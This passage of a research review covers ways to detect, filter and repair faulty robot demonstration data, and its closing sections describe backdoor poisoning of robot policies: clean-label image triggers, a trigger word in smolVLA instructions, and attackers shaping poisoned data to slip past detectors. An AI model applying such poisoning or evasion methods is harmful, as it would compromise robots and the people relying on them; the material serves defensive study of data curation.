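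Liu and colleagues corrupted 30% of the steps in simulated walking, kitchen and robotic-hand tasks. Random corruption shifted every state variable by up to one standard deviation. Adversarial corruption used shifts within the same limit, chosen to make the state look as unpromising as possible to a trained agent. Harsher forms of both also altered actions and rewards.

They then trained five learning methods on the data. CQL, IQL and RIQL estimate the future reward of each action from single transitions, while DT and RDT predict actions from whole sequences. RIQL and RDT include their own defences against corruption. The table shows the average score before and after ADG's repair, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert.

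| Method | Random, states only | Random, all elements | Adversarial, states only | Adversarial, all elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 10.6 → 15.4 | 0.9 → 10.2 | 12.2 → 14.0 | 0.8 → 9.5 |
| IQL | 24.9 → 37.4 | 19.0 → 34.0 | 32.2 → 37.9 | 33.6 → 42.0 |
| RIQL | 24.7 → 40.2 | 22.9 → 37.0 | 31.1 → 39.4 | 27.5 → 39.4 |
| DT | 45.0 → 58.3 | 32.7 → 41.0 | 46.2 → 60.4 | 47.8 → 54.1 |
| RDT | 51.9 → 57.8 | 51.8 → 55.7 | 51.3 → 57.6 | 41.7 → 49.3 |

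Under random corruption, average scores rose by 69.1% for the three methods that use single transitions and by 17.4% for the two that use sequences. Under adversarial corruption, the average across all five rose by 24.4%. The 69.1% gain is large partly because the single-transition methods started from low scores. Their average rose by 12 points, compared with 8 for the sequence methods.

Repair lowered scores on some tasks. RDT's score for hammering a nail under adversarial state corruption fell from 116.6 to 93.4, which is more than the variation between training runs would easily explain. When all elements were randomly corrupted, its score fell on 6 of 12 tasks, although most of the drops were small. RDT already corrects data as it trains, so a second repair has less to fix and can still introduce errors.

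Liu and colleagues also corrupted steps at random, which are easier to repair than a continuous segment. With 30% of steps corrupted, the chance that all ten neighbours of a bad step are also bad is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million, so the denoiser almost always has some correct steps to work from. In a run of 75 corrupted steps, the middle 65 would have no correct neighbours in their slices. Longer slices might help, but they did not test corruption in continuous segments.

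In a smaller test that more closely resembles an edited record, Liu and colleagues set 30% of the recorded actions to zero and left the states unchanged. On three walking and running tasks, repair raised the scores from 3.8 to 31.3, from 14.0 to 45.5 and from 7.2 to 32.7. Training on clean data gave 38.9, 81.8 and 59.9. Reconstruction can therefore recover a good part of the missing actions when the states around them are correct. An attacker's misleading action might be harder to detect than a zero.

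### Filtered and recovered data

Liu and colleagues also compared repairing corrupted steps with discarding them. They trained policies on clean data, on corrupted data, on filtered data with exactly the corrupted steps removed, and on data that ADG had repaired. Filtering did not restore performance to the clean-data level, especially when they used only a tenth of the recordings. Repaired data worked about as well as filtered data for methods that use single transitions, and much better for methods that use sequences.

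The sequence methods did so badly on filtered data because the filter left gaps in their sequences. Gaps also reduce the data available to the other methods, which learn from transitions. A transition contains two successive states, so if 30% of states are removed at random, only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of transitions still have both.

Behaviour cloning that predicts one action from one state would lose only 30%, so repair has a smaller advantage there. Policies that use a history of states or predict several actions at once are more like the sequence methods. This may be one reason Zhang and colleagues' SCIZOR keeps rejected steps in the history and later actions of its training examples.

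When Liu and colleagues used ADG's detector to discard steps instead of repairing them, IQL and RIQL did not consistently improve. Even when they also removed the corrupted steps the detector had missed, the results were worse than with repair. A stricter threshold of 0.1 didn't help either, probably because it removed more good data.

The threshold also affects repair. If it is too low, ADG rebuilds steps that were correct and loses some of the original information. If it is too high, corrupted steps stay in the data and the denoiser learns from them. A value of 0.2 gave the smallest difference between the repaired data and the original. But Liu and colleagues could measure that difference only because they had added the corruption themselves, whereas someone with real faulty recordings has no clean copy to compare them with.

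### Purifying every demonstration

An earlier method repairs all suspect data without a detector. In *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) train a diffusion model on a few optimal demonstrations. They then add noise to each state-action pair in the other demonstrations, which blurs its errors, and use the model to remove the noise. There must be enough noise to blur the errors, but too much produces a random sample from the model that keeps nothing of the original pair.

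The method often worked well. On a simulated running task, purifying lightly corrupted demonstrations raised the return of behaviour cloning from 859 to 4,042. The best noise level was generally higher for worse demonstrations, as the theory predicts. But on Hopper, a one-legged robot, purifying demonstrations with the same level of corruption lowered the return from 3,090 to 1,825, even with a single step of noise. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they repaired good segments.

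Simple smoothing sometimes worked nearly as well as purification. On the most heavily corrupted data for a four-legged robot, a Gaussian filter, which averages neighbouring values, raised the return from −22 to 242, and purification raised it to 261. On the least corrupted data for that robot, the same filter lowered the return from 1,500 to 771, while purification raised it to 2,547. With recordings of people moving a simulated nut towards a peg, purification raised success from 76% to 86% over 50 attempts, a difference that could be due to chance.

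Sojib and colleagues consider this kind of repair impractical for robots that use camera images, because the diffusion model would need too much data. In the tests of ADG and purification, the states consisted of measurements such as positions and speeds. A false position reading is much easier to repair than a corrupted camera image.

### Unusual methods and recoveries

A repair that makes suspect data look more like trusted data can damage correct demonstrations that are merely unusual. Consider a pot with one handle at position 0 and another at position 1. All the trusted demonstrations use the first handle, with a standard deviation s = 0.1. If an ideal purifier adds noise to a recorded position x and removes it again, the average result is

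x × ᾱs² / (ᾱs² + 1 − ᾱ)

where ᾱ is the share of the original signal's variance that remains at the chosen noise level. A correct grasp of the second handle has x = 1. With a little noise, ᾱ = 0.99, it moves to 0.50, halfway between the handles, so the repair turns a success into a miss. With more noise, ᾱ = 0.9, it moves to 0.08, close to the first handle, and the second way of holding the pot disappears from the data.

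Repair can damage recoveries in the same way. In the coffee-making demonstration where the robot nudged a fallen pod upright, a detector like ADG's could wrongly flag the nudge as corruption and replace it with a more typical movement. S2I might treat the nudge as a detour and send the gripper straight to the end of the segment, leaving the pod on its side. The repaired recording would then show the gripper in the right final position but omit the nudge that made success possible.

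### Joining recorded pieces

A repair can reuse recorded actions instead of inventing new ones. The state-level stitching method from Wang, Mei and colleagues selects recorded actions that lead back to trusted states. It works in rounds, and each round after the first uses the states found in the previous round as new targets. For example, if step 40 of one demonstration leads to a trusted state, and step 25 of another leads to a state like the one at step 40, the two steps form a route back that no demonstrator performed in full.

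This method is closer to selection than to repair because it leaves the states and actions unchanged. However, it assumes that the join is valid. A robot holding a nut and one that has just dropped it may be in nearly the same position but need different next actions. The chance of such a mistake grows with each round, so Wang, Mei and colleagues give less weight in training to the states found later.

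*NEEDLEWORK* (Ren, Hou and Song, 2026) generates new actions to connect recorded states, then checks them. Its method, NEEDLE, can cut out a detour, join parts of two successful demonstrations, or lead from a failed attempt into a successful one. It requires only camera images, the robot's own measurements, and a record of whether each attempt succeeded.

In NEEDLE, a connection between two successful demonstrations is useful if it shortens the rest of the task. For example, if a state has 200 steps left in its recording and a 10-step bridge leads from it to a state with 120 steps left, the connection saves 200 − (10 + 120) = 70 steps. One network proposes several action sequences for the bridge. A second network, the verifier, predicts whether each sequence would reach the target and in how many steps. Of the sequences that pass this check, NEEDLE keeps the one that gives the shortest route.

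Both networks learn from short stretches of the existing recordings. Even a failed demonstration correctly records which actions led from one state to the next, so it can help train them. But the networks would learn some false connections from an edited record, where the recorded action did not produce the next state. The verifier might then approve a bridge because of the same false connection that led the first network to propose it.

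Two precautions limit the harm from a bad bridge. The original actions stay in the dataset, including those the bridge bypasses, so an unnecessary repair doesn't erase a recovery or an unusual method. Training on the new actions stops where the bridge ends, because the robot may end up slightly off target, where the next recorded action might not work. Removing these precautions generally reduced success.

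On a real two-armed robot, NEEDLE beat the best baseline by 24 percentage points at folding a sweater (12 more successes) and 18 points at loading a dish rack (9 more), with 50 attempts at each task. The baselines included the stitching method from Wang, Mei and colleagues and a version of SARM's weighting without its annotated stages. Policies trained with the baselines often failed by repeating a poor movement from the demonstrations over and over.

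### Other ways to find the right action

A simulator can test a repair by carrying it out. Antotsiou, Ciliberto and Kim (2021), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning with Trajectorial Augmentation and Correction*, added noise to the actions of expert demonstrations and trained a network to correct them. At each step, the network receives the current state and the noisy action, and the simulator carries out the corrected action, so the next state is a real consequence of the repair. None of the methods above can guarantee this. Training rewards the network for behaviour that a second network can't distinguish from an expert's, and penalises it for moving far from the noisy action.

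The table shows how often the noisy and corrected sequences completed each task.

| Task | Noisy actions | Corrected actions |
|---|---|---|
| Running (HalfCheetah) | 0.7% | 97.6% |
| Balancing a pendulum | 4% | 100% |
| Opening a door | 21% | 56% |
| Hammering a nail | 62% | 63% |
| Turning a pen in the hand | 58% | 46% |

Correction worked almost perfectly on the two simple control tasks but made the pen task worse. For the three tasks with a robotic hand, Antotsiou and colleagues trained the final policy only on corrected sequences that succeeded. This check catches failed repairs but requires a simulator of the task and a clear test of success. The noise affected actions throughout each demonstration, so the experiment doesn't show how well the network would correct a single bad segment.

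*Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair* (Puranic, 2026) uses written rules to repair demonstrations. A formal specification states what must happen and in what order, such as reaching a goal while avoiding an obstacle, and an algorithm changes the segments that break it. The repaired paths then help define rewards for reinforcement learning. This approach doesn't require most demonstrations to be right, and it accepts unusual methods that obey the rules. But somebody has to write rules that cover everything important, which is much easier for the grid worlds and simple navigation tasks Puranic tested than for folding a sweater.

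The corrected actions can also come from a better policy. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) studies robots that act on their own with occasional human corrections. As the policy improves, its later versions choose new actions for the states that earlier versions reached. The method, SeRA, accepts a new action where several versions agree, then trains the policy towards a range of actions around it rather than the exact action. In simulation and on a tomato-picking robot, this worked better than copying either the robot's original actions or the exact new ones. However, the later versions can agree on a wrong action because they descend from the same policy and can share its errors.

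## Whether better detection produces a better policy

A detector can find most of the bad recordings but miss the ones that harm the policy most, or discard good ones that the policy needed. Researchers often judge a detector by how much of the bad data it finds, which doesn't show whether the policy improves. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) tested seven ways of scoring demonstrations, measuring how well each separated good recordings from bad and how well a policy performed after training on the recordings it selected.

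### AUROC

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures detection. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen clean demonstration gets a higher quality score than a randomly chosen defective one. Suppose three clean demonstrations score 9, 7 and 4, and two defective ones score 6 and 2. The clean demonstration scores higher in five of the six clean-defective pairs, all except 4 against 6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

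A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1 and a random one 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the metric tends to rank defective demonstrations above good ones. Reversing the ranking would turn 0.1 into 0.9, but someone without labels wouldn't know to reverse it.

### Seven metrics, two kinds of defect

In Bedi's simulated task, a robot arm picks up an object and carries it to a goal. A scripted controller recorded the clean demonstrations, and Bedi then corrupted 40% of the dataset with either subtle defects or a structural one. The subtle defects were shaky actions, a tremor, a recording cut short, and a loop back over part of the path. The structural defect was an early release, in which the gripper opens and drops the object before reaching the goal.

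Five of the metrics don't use the states. Three of these measure the smoothness of the movement, its length, and the variability of the actions, which Bedi calls entropy and counts as a sign of quality. The fourth is an isolation forest, which finds demonstrations that a few random splits of the data can separate from the rest, and the fifth is an ensemble that combines several action measures. The other two metrics use the states. Nearest neighbours measures how far a demonstration is from the ones most like it, and trajectory alignment measures how well its path agrees with the dataset as a whole.

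Bedi trained every policy on 150 of the demonstrations that the metric kept, so that no policy benefited from more data. Each success rate covers three training runs with 50 attempts each.

| Metric | AUROC, subtle | Success, subtle | AUROC, early release | Success, early release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.97 | 71% | 0.54 | 35% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.87 | – | 0.86 | 48% |
| Length | 0.63 | 57% | 0.50 | 39% |
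| Trajectory alignment | 0.53 | – | 0.76 | 37% |
| Smoothness | 0.48 | 70% | 0.24 | 27% |
| Ensemble | 0.00 | 56% | 0.29 | 32% |
| Entropy | 0.00 | 41% | 0.47 | 31% |
| No filtering | – | 55% | – | 36% |
| Perfect filtering | – | 72% | – | 63% |

For subtle defects, the isolation forest found nearly all the bad demonstrations, and the policy trained after its filtering did about as well as one trained after perfect filtering. But filtering by smoothness gave almost the same success rate, even though its AUROC was close to chance. Success rates for the filtered sets varied by 9 to 20 points between training runs, so Bedi treats them as only suggestive.

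The isolation forest's detection performance fell to chance for early release. Nearest neighbours did best, with an AUROC of 0.86, but raised the policy's success rate only from 36% to 48%. Bedi describes this as recovering a third of the gap to perfect filtering, although the 12-point gain is 45% of the 26.7-point gap. Trajectory alignment barely helped.

### Why averaging doesn't remove an early release

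Bedi attributes the difference between the two kinds of defect to the way behaviour cloning averages the actions recorded in similar states. If each recorded action equals the correct one plus random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the mean of n actions has an error of about σ/√n. With σ = 0.2, the error is 0.02 for 100 demonstrations and 0.002 for 10,000.

An early release is wrong in the same direction every time. Suppose that +1 closes the gripper and −1 opens it, and that 40% of the demonstrations open it at a certain point on the way to the goal. The mean command there is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 regardless of the number of demonstrations, so more data only makes the policy's estimate of this wrong average more precise.

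The subtle defects didn't average out completely either, since they lowered success from 72% to 55%. One reason may be that a recording cut short is missing the end of the task, rather than containing noise that could average out.

### How much corruption a good detector leaves

A detector with an AUROC of 0.86 can still leave many defective demonstrations in the training set. Suppose that 40% of demonstrations are defective, that quality scores are normally distributed with the same spread in the clean and defective groups, and that the filter keeps the 60% with the highest scores. About 18% of the kept demonstrations are then defective, compared with about 25% at an AUROC of 0.76.

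If success rises linearly from 36% with 40% bad data to 63% with none, these selections should give success rates of about 51% and 46%. Nearest neighbours came close to its predicted rate, at 48%. Trajectory alignment fell well short of its own, at 37%, so it was less useful than its AUROC suggested.

The two policies succeeded 72 and 56 times in 150 attempts, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all seven metrics, better detection tended to go with better policies. The rank correlation between AUROC and success on early release is 0.86, where 1 means that both rank the metrics in the same order. The audit therefore gives strong evidence that detection scores overstate how much a filter will help, but only weak evidence that choosing a filter by its detection score leads to the wrong choice.

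Bedi used one simple task, one type of policy and three training runs. Bedi chose the defects so that one kind shows in the actions and the other only in the path, so the isolation forest's failure is partly a result of that choice. Every metric gives each demonstration a single score, so the experiment can't show whether scoring segments would have found the releases more reliably.

### A second test with different winners

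Bedi repeated the comparison with a more realistic physics simulator in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, where 64 of 80 demonstrations had an early release. Better detection no longer went with a higher success rate. The best detector, the time at which the gripper first opened, had an AUROC of 0.80, but its policy succeeded only 13% of the time. Trajectory alignment had an AUROC of 0.64, and its policy succeeded 90% of the time, close to the 93% of a policy trained only on the clean demonstrations.

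However, every filter kept 60 of the 80 demonstrations, and only 16 of the 80 were clean. Even a perfect ranking would have left 44 defective ones, or 73% of the training set, so the successful policies trained mostly on recordings in which the object is dropped. Success rose from 3% to 90% while the defective share fell from 80% to 73% at best, so the policy must have been near a tipping point, where a few demonstrations determine whether it learns to hold the object or let go. Results for nearest neighbours also varied by 42 points between runs. A test this unstable gives little information about which metric is better.

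The paper's warning about episode length is more useful. The defective recordings ran to the 500-step limit, while successful ones ended after about 325 steps. Five metrics, including trajectory alignment, were mostly measuring this difference in length. Their AUROCs were a perfect 1.00 on the full recordings but fell to between 0.44 and 0.76 when Bedi cut every recording to 324 steps.

*Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (Bassi, 2026) found the same problem in recordings of real operators moving a can. A published smoothness metric separated the best operators from the worst with an AUROC of 0.95, but recording length alone reached 0.96. Among recordings of similar length, the metric's AUROC fell to 0.63.

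Bassi also used these metrics to choose half of a dataset of machine-generated attempts, most of which had failed. One metric measures how far a movement strays from a smoothed copy of itself. Policies trained on the half chosen with this metric succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 36% for a random half. The metric gave better scores to failed attempts because they often hovered in place, while successful ones included a large movement to reach and grasp the can.

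### Scores for each stage

An early release affects only one stage of the task, which suggests scoring the stages separately. *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (Bedi, 2026) divided each demonstration into approach, descent, lift and transport, and chose the metric that worked best for each stage. It then ranked the demonstrations at each stage, averaged each demonstration's four ranks, and kept the best 60 of 80. The table gives the average success over five training runs for this method, for one metric applied to every stage, and for one metric applied to the whole recording.

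| Selection | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best metric for each stage | 86% | 78% | 23% |
| One metric for every stage | 91% | 83% | 48% |
| One metric for the whole recording | 92% | 58% | 31% |
| No filtering | 11% | 64% | 13% |

Choosing a metric for each stage was never the best approach. Bedi attributes this to averaging across stages, which dilutes the evidence from a defective one. For example, on a scale where 1 is best, a defective demonstration might rank at 0.1 for the lift and 0.8 for the other three stages, for an average of 0.63. A clean demonstration that ranks at 0.9 for the lift and 0.4 for the other stages averages 0.53, so the defective one looks better.

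This result counts against averaging stage scores but not against removing segments, because Bedi kept or discarded whole demonstrations. Discarding a bad lift meant discarding the good approach in the same demonstration. The differences are also uncertain, since the five Task 2 runs using stage-by-stage metrics had success rates of 90%, 0%, 100%, 100% and 100%.

### CUPID

Some methods measure a demonstration's effect on the policy instead of its quality. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, first train a policy on all the demonstrations and let it attempt the task m times. Each attempt gets R = 1 if it succeeds and R = −1 if it fails. They then estimate which demonstrations made the policy act as it did. For a recorded action a in state s, and an action a′ that the policy took in state s′ during an attempt, the influence is

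I = −∇ log π(a′ | s′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, ℓ is the cloning loss and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. I estimates how much more likely the policy would become to take a′ if the recorded pair had more weight in training. The score of a demonstration ξ adds this up over all pairs of actions:

Ψ(ξ) = (1/m) Σ over attempts (R/T) × Σ I

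where T is the number of steps. Suppose a demonstration's total influence, after dividing by T, is 1 on a successful attempt and 2 on each of three failed ones. Its score is (1 − 2 − 2 − 2)/4 = −1.25, so removing it should help.

In one real-robot test, the demonstrations showed two ways of putting a bin under a shelf. Twice as many showed sliding the bin as picking it up. Agia and colleagues then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding became unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and never succeeded. After CUPID changed the mix of demonstrations, success rose to between 84% and 88%. DemInf, which judges quality without running the policy, kept too many sliding demonstrations because they were more consistent. None of the recordings contained an error, so no test for corruption would have found the problem.

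CUPID used 100 attempts per task in simulation and 25 on the real robot. The calculation takes about as much compute as training the policy, and the amount grows quickly with model size. For a robot model with billions of parameters, *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the standard calculation at 8,055 GPU-hours and reduces it to 26 with approximations.

An independent test found smaller benefits. In *CuraEval*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote their own version of CUPID and used it to choose half of 300 demonstrations of the Square task. A policy trained on that half succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 71% for a random half and 80% for all the data. The difference from random selection was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. When they ranked the demonstrations using three separately trained policies, the rankings correlated at only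 0.16 to 0.31. Agia and colleagues had already found that removing almost any demonstration from Square lowers success, so a filter can do little to help on this task.

CUPID's score is a sum over individual steps, so in principle one could sum it over a segment, but Agia and colleagues tested only whole demonstrations. In *Quality over Quantity*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) tried a related score on single steps, using 10 trusted demonstrations where CUPID uses the policy's attempts. On a real robot that grasps bananas, selecting single steps produced a worse policy than selecting whole demonstrations by their average score. In early experiments, selecting single steps had picked many similar grasping moments and left out much of the reaching. Lee and colleagues suggest trying segments next.

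### Demo-SCORE

Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, also learn from a policy's attempts, but without calculating influence. Their method, Demo-SCORE, works as follows:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations, saving copies at several points during training.
2. Let each copy attempt the task, and record which attempts succeed.
3. Train small classifiers to predict from a single state whether the attempt it came from succeeded. Keep the one that works best on attempts by the last copy.
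4. Average its predictions over each demonstration, and discard demonstrations below a threshold.
5. Train a new policy on the rest.

The threshold is the classifier's average prediction over the attempts it trained on. On simulated Square tasks that mixed several ways of grasping the nut, success rose from 80% to 94% with 100 attempts per copy. Success was still 92% when each classifier trained on 10 attempts, with another 50 for checking. Adding the policy's successful attempts to the training data, without removing any demonstrations, gave 88% with 100 attempts per copy. On four real-robot tasks, Demo-SCORE raised success by almost 30 percentage points on average.

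Chen, Lessing and colleagues also tried removing short chunks of demonstrations instead of whole ones. This gave 93% success on the Square tasks, about the same as the 94% from removing whole demonstrations. The demonstrations differed in their overall strategy, so the unreliable ones may have had few good chunks to save. The result shows that removing chunks can work, but it is weak evidence about recordings with one short error.

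Demo-SCORE gives every state in a failed attempt the same label, including the states before anything went wrong. Its classifier can therefore learn to predict failure from whatever failed attempts have in common, even if it didn't cause them. In a test by Agia and colleagues, a robot had to pull out a book, sometimes with another book on top. The policy chose the wrong movement because it had learned to associate that movement with a white background. Demo-SCORE appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book, while CUPID traced them to the demonstrations with a white background and raised success from 44% to 84%. Demo-SCORE also couldn't run on the bin task, because the original policy never succeeded and so gave the classifier no successes to learn from.

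Both methods need a robot that can fail safely and someone or something to judge each attempt. They also measure performance only in the situations the attempts cover, so a demonstration that matters in a rare situation may appear to have no effect.

### A fair test of segment methods

A fair test would start with demonstrations in which researchers had planted errors at known steps. It should include edited records and re-executed errors, and place the same error in both critical and forgiving states. Clean and corrupted recordings should have similar lengths, so that a detector can't succeed by measuring duration. The researchers would then train the same kind of policy on six datasets, three of them from the sample-efficiency test proposed earlier:

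| Training data | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Trusted demonstrations only | Shows whether the suspect data help at all |
| Trusted and all suspect data | Measures the harm from doing nothing |
| Trusted data and random suspect segments | Separates the choice of segments from the amount of data |
| Trusted data and suspect demonstrations that pass as a whole | Represents the older practice |
| Trusted data and suspect segments that pass | Measures the benefit of dividing recordings |
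| Trusted data and every unaltered suspect segment | Gives the result of perfect detection |

The comparison needs a policy trained only on trusted demonstrations, because Dasgupta's defence did no better than clean demonstrations alone. The version that repairs errors should use the same detector as the version that discards them, since the response to an error can matter as much as finding it. For example, *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) used one detector to find demonstrations with the wrong written instruction. The success rate was 74% with these demonstrations left unchanged, 79% with them removed, and 90% with their instructions corrected.

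Comparing policies trained on equal amounts of data leaves out the main advantage of filtering by segment, which is that it keeps more data. In the earlier example of 1,000 demonstrations, a perfect filter on whole demonstrations keeps 100,000 steps, and a perfect filter on individual steps keeps 205,000. Training both policies on 100,000 steps would compare the quality of the selected data. Training each policy on everything its filter kept would then show the value of the extra 105,000 steps. Data volume should be measured in steps because demonstrations differ in length.

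Repeating this comparison with, say, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 trusted demonstrations would show how each policy's success rate changes with that number on each dataset. The detector would have to use only the trusted demonstrations given to the policy. If the trusted-only policy needed 30 demonstrations to reach 80% success and the policy with added segments needed 10, the segments would have saved 20 trusted demonstrations. If the two success curves met at 10 demonstrations, adding segments would help only people with fewer than 10. For methods like CUPID and Demo-SCORE, the comparison should also count the policy's attempts, because the time spent on them could go into recording more demonstrations.

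The number of training runs limits how small a difference the test can detect. If success varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, detecting a 5-point difference 80% of the time takes about 16 runs of each policy. Detecting a 2-point difference, like GiB's lead over BED in simulation, takes about 98. In Bassi's experiments, all four metrics seemed to do worse than no filtering after five runs, but after ten, two no longer differed clearly from it. The results also depended on the type of policy. Selecting the demonstrations with the least jerky movements made no clear difference to ordinary behaviour cloning, but raised a diffusion policy's success from 12% to 21%.

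Researchers should also set the evaluation rules before they see any results. Xu, Chen and colleagues trained policies on the shortest 75% of the Square demonstrations and compared them with policies trained on all of them. Filtering first appeared to raise success from 77% to 87%. They then changed which saved copy of each policy they reported, how many attempts they ran and which random starting positions they used. With the same three training seeds, filtering lowered success from 80.5% to 79.5%.

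## Poisoning that segment tests can miss

All the tests described so far check the recording itself for faults, such as an odd path, an action that differs from those in other demonstrations, or a stretch without progress. A backdoor attack may cause none of these. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a mark in the camera image or a word in the instruction, to a few training examples and links it to a particular response. The trained policy then behaves normally until it encounters the trigger. In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker changes only the images and leaves every recorded action correct.

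### Correct actions, marked images

Kalra, Datta and colleagues tested clean-label backdoors on behaviour cloning in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*. They used Car Racing, a game in which the policy sees a 96 × 96 pixel image and chooses between accelerating, braking, steering left, steering right and doing nothing. A reinforcement learning agent supplied the demonstrations. The researchers added a 3 × 3 pixel red square to some of the images in which the agent accelerated. They didn't change the labels, since accelerating was the right action.

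One attack added a square to 5% of the accelerating images, or 2.31% of the whole dataset. The cloned policy then accelerated in 96% of images that contained the square, compared with 31% for a policy trained on unmarked data. Without the square, its average reward was 839, compared with 841 for the other policy. When the attack used a less conspicuous patch of random noise, the policy accelerated in 80% of images that contained the patch, and its average reward without the patch was 837.

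In LunarLander, wrong actions did little harm until there were enough altered demonstrations to compete with correct ones in the same kind of state. Images with the square have no correct examples to compete with, because every training image that contains it is labeled "accelerate". Even if the attacker supplies only a few of these images, they are the only examples of what to do when the square appears.

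Marking too many images was counterproductive. The reward stayed fairly steady until Kalra and colleagues had marked 70% to 80% of the accelerating images, and it collapsed at 100%. They suggest that unstable training caused the collapse, but a simpler explanation is that at 100% the policy has no example of accelerating without the square, so it doesn't learn to accelerate on an ordinary track.

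The damage also depends on when the trigger appears. The table shows the average reward when the researchers showed the trigger at up to 100 steps, choosing steps where the policy was almost certain that some other action was right.

| Trigger | Never shown | Shown at random steps | Shown at chosen steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 833 | 795 | −4,732 |
| Noise patch | 858 | 842 | 577 |

Accelerating on a straight road is mostly harmless, but accelerating into a bend can take the car off the track. This fits Ciftci and colleagues' finding that errors matter most at critical states. The −4,732 has a standard error of 1,179, so its exact size is uncertain, but the policy clearly failed.

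Kalra and colleagues did not run any of the segment tests on their data, so how those tests would perform has to be inferred. The poisoning leaves the car's path, its speed and the return unchanged, so a Fréchet distance calculated from the car's positions would be 0, and a progress predictor like SCIZOR's would probably find normal progress. GiB, the method from Sojib and colleagues, uses features of the camera images, so it could detect the square if the network has learned to represent it, but marks in about 2% of the images would barely change a subtask's average. CUPID and Demo-SCORE judge demonstrations by the policy's own attempts, which don't include the square.

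Discarding segments would waste good data, because the marked examples show correct driving and only 9 of the 9,216 pixels in each marked image are corrupted. It would be more direct to search for one small pattern that recurs with the same action. Restoring the pixels in that pattern would repair the record completely.

### Cleaning images while the robot works

A defence can also clean the camera images before they reach the policy, leaving the training data unchanged. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried this on two industrial arms in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*. They poisoned five episodes, a tenth of the data, by placing an ordinary workshop object in view and altering one stretch of actions. In the examples they show, the robot drops the part while lifting it. Across both arms and two tasks, the policies succeeded in 37 of 40 attempts without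 the object and failed as intended in 36 of 40 attempts with it.

The actions in this attack are wrong, so a segment test might well find the drop. But once the policy has learned the response, further training on clean data may not remove it. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tried three amounts of extra training, and after each one the robot failed the sorting task in all five attempts. It completed the task in all five when they covered suspicious parts of the workspace in the camera image, away from anything involved in the task. However, they also report one successful attack in five attempts with this defence, which is hard to reconcile with five successes. The defence also depends on the trigger being in the background, so an attacker could try to evade it by putting the trigger on the object the robot handles.

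### One or three poisoned episodes

Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, used a word as the trigger. Their robot arm had to pick up a Lego brick and place it on a black square. Its policy was smolVLA, a small, openly available vision-language-action model. They trained it on 320 clean episodes, then trained three versions further on the clean episodes plus zero, one or three poisoned ones. In each poisoned episode, the instruction contained the trigger word, the camera image was frozen and every action was the same fixed position.

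The table shows how often each version placed the brick, over 30 attempts without the word and 90 with it.

| Poisoned episodes added | Success without the word | Success with the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | About 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | About 50% | 0% |

With three poisoned episodes, the arm went to the fixed position and stayed there. With one poisoned episode, it still moved much as it should but rarely finished the task. The word worked at the beginning, middle or end of the instruction, even though it appeared only at the beginning in the poisoned episodes.

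The unfamiliar word alone lowered the unpoisoned model's success from about 50% to 27.8%, so the effect of one poisoned episode is the drop from 27.8% to 6.7%, or from 25 successes to 6. That drop is too large to be due to chance between attempts. However, Bühler and Schutera trained only one model at each level, so the results don't show how much the effect would vary between training runs.

Cutting these episodes into segments recovers no usable data, because no part of them is sound. They should be easy to detect, though this is also an inference, since Bühler and Schutera tested no detector. An arm that never moves makes no progress, so SCIZOR should give every window a bad score. The arm's path ends where it began, far from the end of any trusted path, so the Fréchet distance would be large. BED compares final states and would probably find the same fault. A script that cuts recordings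 at gripper changes would find nowhere to cut, which would also signal a problem.

A more careful attacker would replace the frozen robot with one that competently performs a different task, as in the poisoned episodes in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Such episodes would pass a test for smoothness or steady progress, but comparing them with trusted demonstrations of the instructed task could still reveal that the robot had moved the wrong object. With 1% of the data poisoned, earlier attacks of this kind achieved the attacker's goal in only 7.7% to 17.9% of attempts on average. The paper's stronger attack also requires control over training.

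It is also unclear whether a poisoning attack's success depends on the number of poisoned episodes or on their share of the dataset. Bühler and Schutera point to research on language models in which a nearly constant number of poisoned samples was enough to compromise models of very different sizes. If robot policies behave the same way, adding clean data gives little protection. Bühler and Schutera recommend checking where contributed recordings come from, which doesn't depend on the recordings looking wrong.

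### Attackers who know the test

Dasgupta expects attackers to learn what the classifier rejects and design demonstrations to get past it, and suggests modelling this as a game between attacker and learner, but does not test the idea. The paper's results already include a mild example of the problem. The classifier accepted some demonstrations in full after the gradient-based attack had altered them, even though that attack was not designed to avoid detection.

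Under the noise model from the discussion of segment length, changes are harder to find when they are spread over more segments. Suppose a test averages noisy scores over segments of 100 steps, wrongly rejects 5% of sound segments, and has μ/σ = 0.5. If 100 segments each contain 40 wrong steps, z is 2 and the test catches about 64 of the segments, leaving 1,440 wrong steps in the data. If the same 4,000 wrong steps are spread over 400 segments, with 10 in each, z falls to 0.5 and the test catches only about 50 segments, leaving 3,500 wrong steps.

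Spreading the errors weakens the attack, because correct actions tend to outnumber wrong ones in each kind of state. An attacker can avoid this problem by using a trigger.

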